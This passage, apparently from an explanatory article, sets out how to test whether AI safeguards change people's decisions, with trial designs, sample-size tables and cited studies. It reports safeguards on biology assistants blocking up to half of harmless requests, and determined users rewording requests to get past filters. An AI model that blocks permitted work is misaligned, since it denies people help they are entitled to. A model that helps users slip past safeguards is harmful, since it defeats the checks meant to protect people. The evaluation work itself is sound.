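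These lawsuits may uncover records of how ChatGPT answered people who later died, and of what OpenAI knew about the risks. They can't show how often ChatGPT's safeguards work, because people who called a helpline at ChatGPT's suggestion and recovered have no reason to sue.

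## Testing whether a safeguard changed decisions

Lawsuits gather cases in which a safeguard may have failed. Measuring its decision effect takes a comparison group.

Suppose a company lets managers use an AI assistant when they decide whether to keep new employees after a trial period. It wants to know whether a safeguard would stop managers from dismissing people because of a faulty summary. The test has six steps:

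1. Name the decision and when to observe it. The company records whether the manager keeps or dismisses the employee, on the day the manager decides and again after any appeal.
2. Choose what to compare the safeguard with.
3. Assign managers to groups at random, if that is ethical, so that careful managers are equally likely to end up in each group.
4. Follow the managers beyond the chat. The assistant's log ends before the decision, so the company needs personnel records and a short interview.
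5. Count displacement and harm to legitimate users, such as managers who switched to a personal chatbot or who lost accurate help and decided worse.
6. Report the results for everyone assigned, including managers who ignored the assistant or left the trial.

### Choosing the comparison

A full test has four groups:

| Group | What the manager gets | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The employee's file | Shows how often managers decide badly on their own |
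| AI without the safeguard | The file, a summary and a recommendation | Shows what the AI adds, for better or worse |
| AI with the filter | The file and a summary, but no recommendation | Shows the filter's decision effect, compared with unrestricted AI |
| AI with choice support | The file, a summary and a recommendation, with a required written reason | Shows whether support works better than the filter |

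If the company can test only two groups, it should compare the assistant with and without the safeguard. This comparison would not show whether managers decide better with the assistant than without it.

The company also needs to know which decisions were wrong. It could write practice cases in which the summary leaves out something important, such as sick leave, and count how often managers follow the bad recommendation. These cases have a known right answer, but managers may take more care when somebody's job is at stake. Planting errors in real files would put employees at risk. For real cases, experienced reviewers could instead judge the decisions from the files, without knowing which group the manager was in.

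A trial by the UK AI Security Institute shows why the comparison group matters. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and asked them two to three weeks later what they had done. Of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group who had talked about their hobbies. Even the difference of about 16 percentage points compares different kinds of advice, because the chatbot sometimes made suggestions to the control group too.

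The trial also randomly assigned some participants to a model with a safeguard: instructions based on good practice in psychological therapy. These instructions had no reliable effect on how many people followed the advice or how often the model produced harmful advice. For all participants, a filter replaced harmful messages before they appeared. Without it, 22 people would have seen at least one potentially harmful message, so the filter protected at most 1% of participants from harmful advice. Some of them might have ignored the advice anyway.

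*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used a design close to the four groups above. It assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or no AI. The three AI groups discussed personal problems in 12 sessions over three weeks and reported what they did about them. The group without AI only answered the surveys, so any difference between it and the AI groups could partly come from spending 12 sessions thinking about a problem. Asking that group to write about their problems for as long would have made the comparison fairer.

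### Keeping people off AI, and watching where they go

Keeping a control group from using AI is hard when most participants already use it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that members of such a group may encounter AI in search results or use it after hours.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, show what such a test requires. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Of those in the 14-day group who finished the study, 81% complied fully. The researchers had to rely on participants' own reports about using other chatbots on their phones. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week,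 so the study probably missed the people who depend on it most.

Some participants asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. Researchers who check only whether people switched to other chatbots would miss this. In the managers' trial, interviewers should also ask about colleagues and search engines.

The company has reason to block outside AI tools such as ChatGPT in the no-AI group, because managers who secretly use them make the comparison less accurate. It should leave those tools available to the group with the filter. Managers may turn to them when the filter withholds a recommendation, and preventing this would make the filter look more effective than it will be in ordinary use.

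The company should also keep the same version of the model throughout, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends. Otherwise an update could change decisions at the same time as the safeguard.

Harm to legitimate users needs its own measure. Managers with the filter might dismiss fewer people unfairly but keep more who can't do the job, or take twice as long to decide. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a test of biology assistants, set a limit of 20% on the share of harmless requests a safeguard could block. The two systems it tested might block as many as 51.8% and 40.9%, so neither met the limit, although both distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones better than chance.

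That study measured only outputs, but it found that one safeguard's effect can be wrongly attributed to another. The model provider's own protections accounted for almost all of the systems' ability to separate harmful from harmless requests. Two controls added on top of them either had no effect on that ability or slightly reduced it. To test its own filter, the company therefore has to switch off only that filter for one group and keep the provider's protections on for both.

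### How many people a trial needs

A trial with too few people can easily miss a real effect. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they expect. At the usual 5% significance level, they also accept a 5% chance of getting a significant result when there is no effect.

The number of people needed in each group, *n*, depends on the two percentages the trial has to tell apart. *Statistical primer*, a guide to these calculations, gives a standard formula, which for 80% power at the 5% level is:

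*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates without and with the safeguard, and *p̄* is their average. The last column of this table uses a stricter 0.5% level, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about AI's effects:

| Effect the trial should detect | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
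|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice falls from 80% to 70% | About 290 | About 500 |
| Following wrong advice falls from 80% to 75% | About 1,100 | About 1,900 |
| A harmful decision falls from 5% to 4% | About 6,700 | About 11,400 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people a trial needs. Trials of rare decisions must be large because preventing even a fifth of those decisions lowers the overall rate only slightly, by one percentage point in the last row.

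These are minimum numbers. If a fifth of participants are likely to drop out, the company should recruit about 360 people per group instead of 290. Managers in the same team may also discuss the assistant, so assigning whole teams to a group may be better. Assigning by team requires more participants because colleagues tend to make similar decisions.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects this approach. After a trial of a protocol on volunteers, the paper concludes that studies of how AI helps people should describe changes in behaviour and not seek statistical power. A small descriptive study can be useful. For example, watching ten managers might reveal that they all write "fine" in the box for reasons. But the paper's argument assumes that nobody needs the study for a yes-or-no decision, and a company has to make one when it decides whether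 to switch on a safeguard.

### The harm that AI help adds

A filter can prevent only the harm that AI help would have added. If people who want to do something dangerous succeed just as often with a search engine, blocking the AI's answers won't reduce the number who succeed.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) measured how much AI added to what beginners could do in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using safe materials. They randomly assigned 77 people to have the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have the internet with AI tools blocked. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core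 tasks.

Leading models were already beating experts on written biology tests, so tests of the models' answers would have suggested a larger effect. In the laboratory, beginners had trouble getting accurate answers on some tasks, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial used mid-2025 models with their safety classifiers switched off, and no group used a filtered version, so it did not test filters. Its result suggests that a filter on those models would have had little effect on how many beginners finished within eight weeks. The trial did not measure whether access to AI makes people more likely to attempt something dangerous, because everyone had agreed to try the tasks.

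Even for those models, the trial does not rule out a considerable effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of people to finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few finished, the AI group's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, AI raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, though a small reduction was also possible. Current models are more capable, so a new trial could have a different result.

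The trial also shows why researchers should report results for everyone they assigned. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but the people who stay to the end may differ between groups. On one task, growing cells, 68.8% of everyone assigned to AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (*P* = 0.025). Hong and colleagues reported both results and based their main conclusions on everyone assigned.

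Almost equal numbers left each group in this trial, but dropout can differ between groups. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. In the managers' trial, those who find writing reasons tiresome might stop using the assistant. If the company analysed only those who kept writing reasons, it would be comparing its most patient managers with everybody else.

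The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a reporting standard for randomised trials, includes a diagram of how many people entered and left each group. The company's conclusion should also name the people, the task, the comparison and the period. For example, it could report that among 580 managers judging practice cases over one month, requiring a reason lowered acceptance of wrong recommendations by 10 percentage points (margin of error 3 to 17) compared with the same assistant without the requirement. That claim would be sound for practice cases, but the company would need a further trial to extend it to real dismissals.

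### Estimating how many harmful decisions a filter prevents

Before paying for a trial, a provider can make a rough estimate. In an invented example, 1,000 people are about to make a harmful decision:

- 40% of them rely on content that the filter covers, which leaves 400.
- The filter detects 90% of those, so it stops 360.
- 30% of the people stopped neither get the help elsewhere nor act anyway, so 108 change their decision.

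The calculation is 1,000 × 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 108. The filter detects nine tenths of what it covers but prevents about a tenth of the harmful decisions. This table changes one input at a time:

| Input | Starting value | Decisions prevented if it rises by 10 percentage points | Decisions prevented if it rises to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who rely on covered content | 40% | 135 | 270 |
| Share of those whom the filter detects | 90% | 120 | 120 |
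| Share of those stopped who give up | 30% | 144 | 360 |

The share who give up matters most here because it is the lowest of the three and has the most room to improve. Raising it from 30% to 34% would prevent slightly more decisions than perfect detection, which would prevent only 12 more. In another case, coverage might be the main limit. If only 5% of harmful decisions relied on covered content, the filter could prevent at most 50 of them, however well it worked.

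The share of people who give up is also the hardest to measure. Developers can test detection on known examples, but logs don't show who gave up. If the share is between 10% and 50%, the filter prevents between 36 and 180 decisions.

Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one describes the people left after the previous step. A detection rate from a standard test may be too high for determined users, who reword their requests. These users may also be the least likely to give up.

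The estimate leaves out harm to honest users. Suppose the filter also stops 5,000 harmless requests, and 1% of those blocks lead to a harmful decision because the user lacks the answer. That adds 50 harmful decisions and reduces the net benefit to 58, if all the decisions are equally serious.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a more detailed model to estimate risk from safeguard tests, and calls it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It argues that an uncertain model is usually better than none, but warns that always assuming the worst could burden companies unnecessarily. A provider can use such a model to decide what to measure next. In the invented example, a study of what people do after a refusal would be more useful than another test of detection.

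Evaluators can also use the estimate to judge whether a trial is realistic. If 5% of users would make the harmful decision without the filter, preventing 108 in every 1,000 such decisions would lower the rate to about 4.5%. A trial would need about 24,000 people in each group to detect that drop.

### Figures that look like a decision effect

The most convenient figure is the number of blocks. In the example, the log would contain 360 correct blocks and 5,000 wrong ones. The correct blocks alone would be more than three times the number of harmful decisions prevented, and a provider that reported every block as a harm prevented would claim 5,360.

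User satisfaction is also easy to measure, but it can rise as decisions get worse, as it did with the flattering AI. It still helps predict whether people will switch to another tool.

Another common mistake is comparing users who got a refusal directly with users who got an answer, because the two groups usually asked for different things.

### When randomising would be unethical

To test a safeguard, a company can reasonably ask only half its managers for a written reason, but a provider can't give weapon instructions to half the people who ask for them or turn off the helpline referral for half the users who talk about suicide.

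Sometimes a provider can randomise something safer than removing the safeguard. If experts consider two wordings of a referral equally acceptable, the provider can assign them at random and ask helplines which one leads to more calls. Researchers can also replace a dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills, as Hong and colleagues did. Both approaches leave part of the question open. Comparing two referrals, for example, can't show what would happen without any.

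Another approach compares comments that score just above a filter's deletion threshold with those just below it. The comments are much like each other, but those above the threshold are far more likely to be deleted. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), the Facebook study described earlier, used this approach to study software for finding threats and incitement, with a dataset of 412 million comments. The researchers took each user's first comment that scored within 0.05 of the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, and tracked what the user did for up to 28 days.

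Some comments below the threshold were also deleted, for instance because users reported them, and some above it stayed up, so the analysis accounted for how much the chance of deletion jumped at the threshold. Users whose comments Facebook deleted broke fewer rules afterward. They also posted less at first, but that effect faded sooner than the drop in rule-breaking.

An AI provider could compare people whose first request scored just above its blocking threshold with people whose first request scored just below it. The comparison should use only first requests because people who reword a request until it passes would otherwise end up in the group below the threshold, and they are probably more determined than the rest. The provider would still need to find out what both groups did outside the chat. The result would apply only to borderline requests, so it could not show how a block affects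 people whose requests are plainly dangerous.

Kireyev's comparison of chance refusals avoids deliberately exposing anyone to risky answers, but it needs a model that answers the same request inconsistently.

Researchers can also follow the same people over time. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) tracked users of ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, before and after moderators removed one of their comments, and found that they broke fewer rules afterwards. But people often attract a moderator's attention when they are behaving unusually badly, and might have calmed down anyway, so the researchers also used the delay before moderators acted. Studies of automatic filters can't do this because the filters act immediately.

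A provider can test a safeguard by introducing it in stages. If it has to launch alerts to parents gradually anyway, it can choose at random which regions get them first, then compare helpline calls and hospital admissions in those regions with those in the remaining regions until they get the alerts too.
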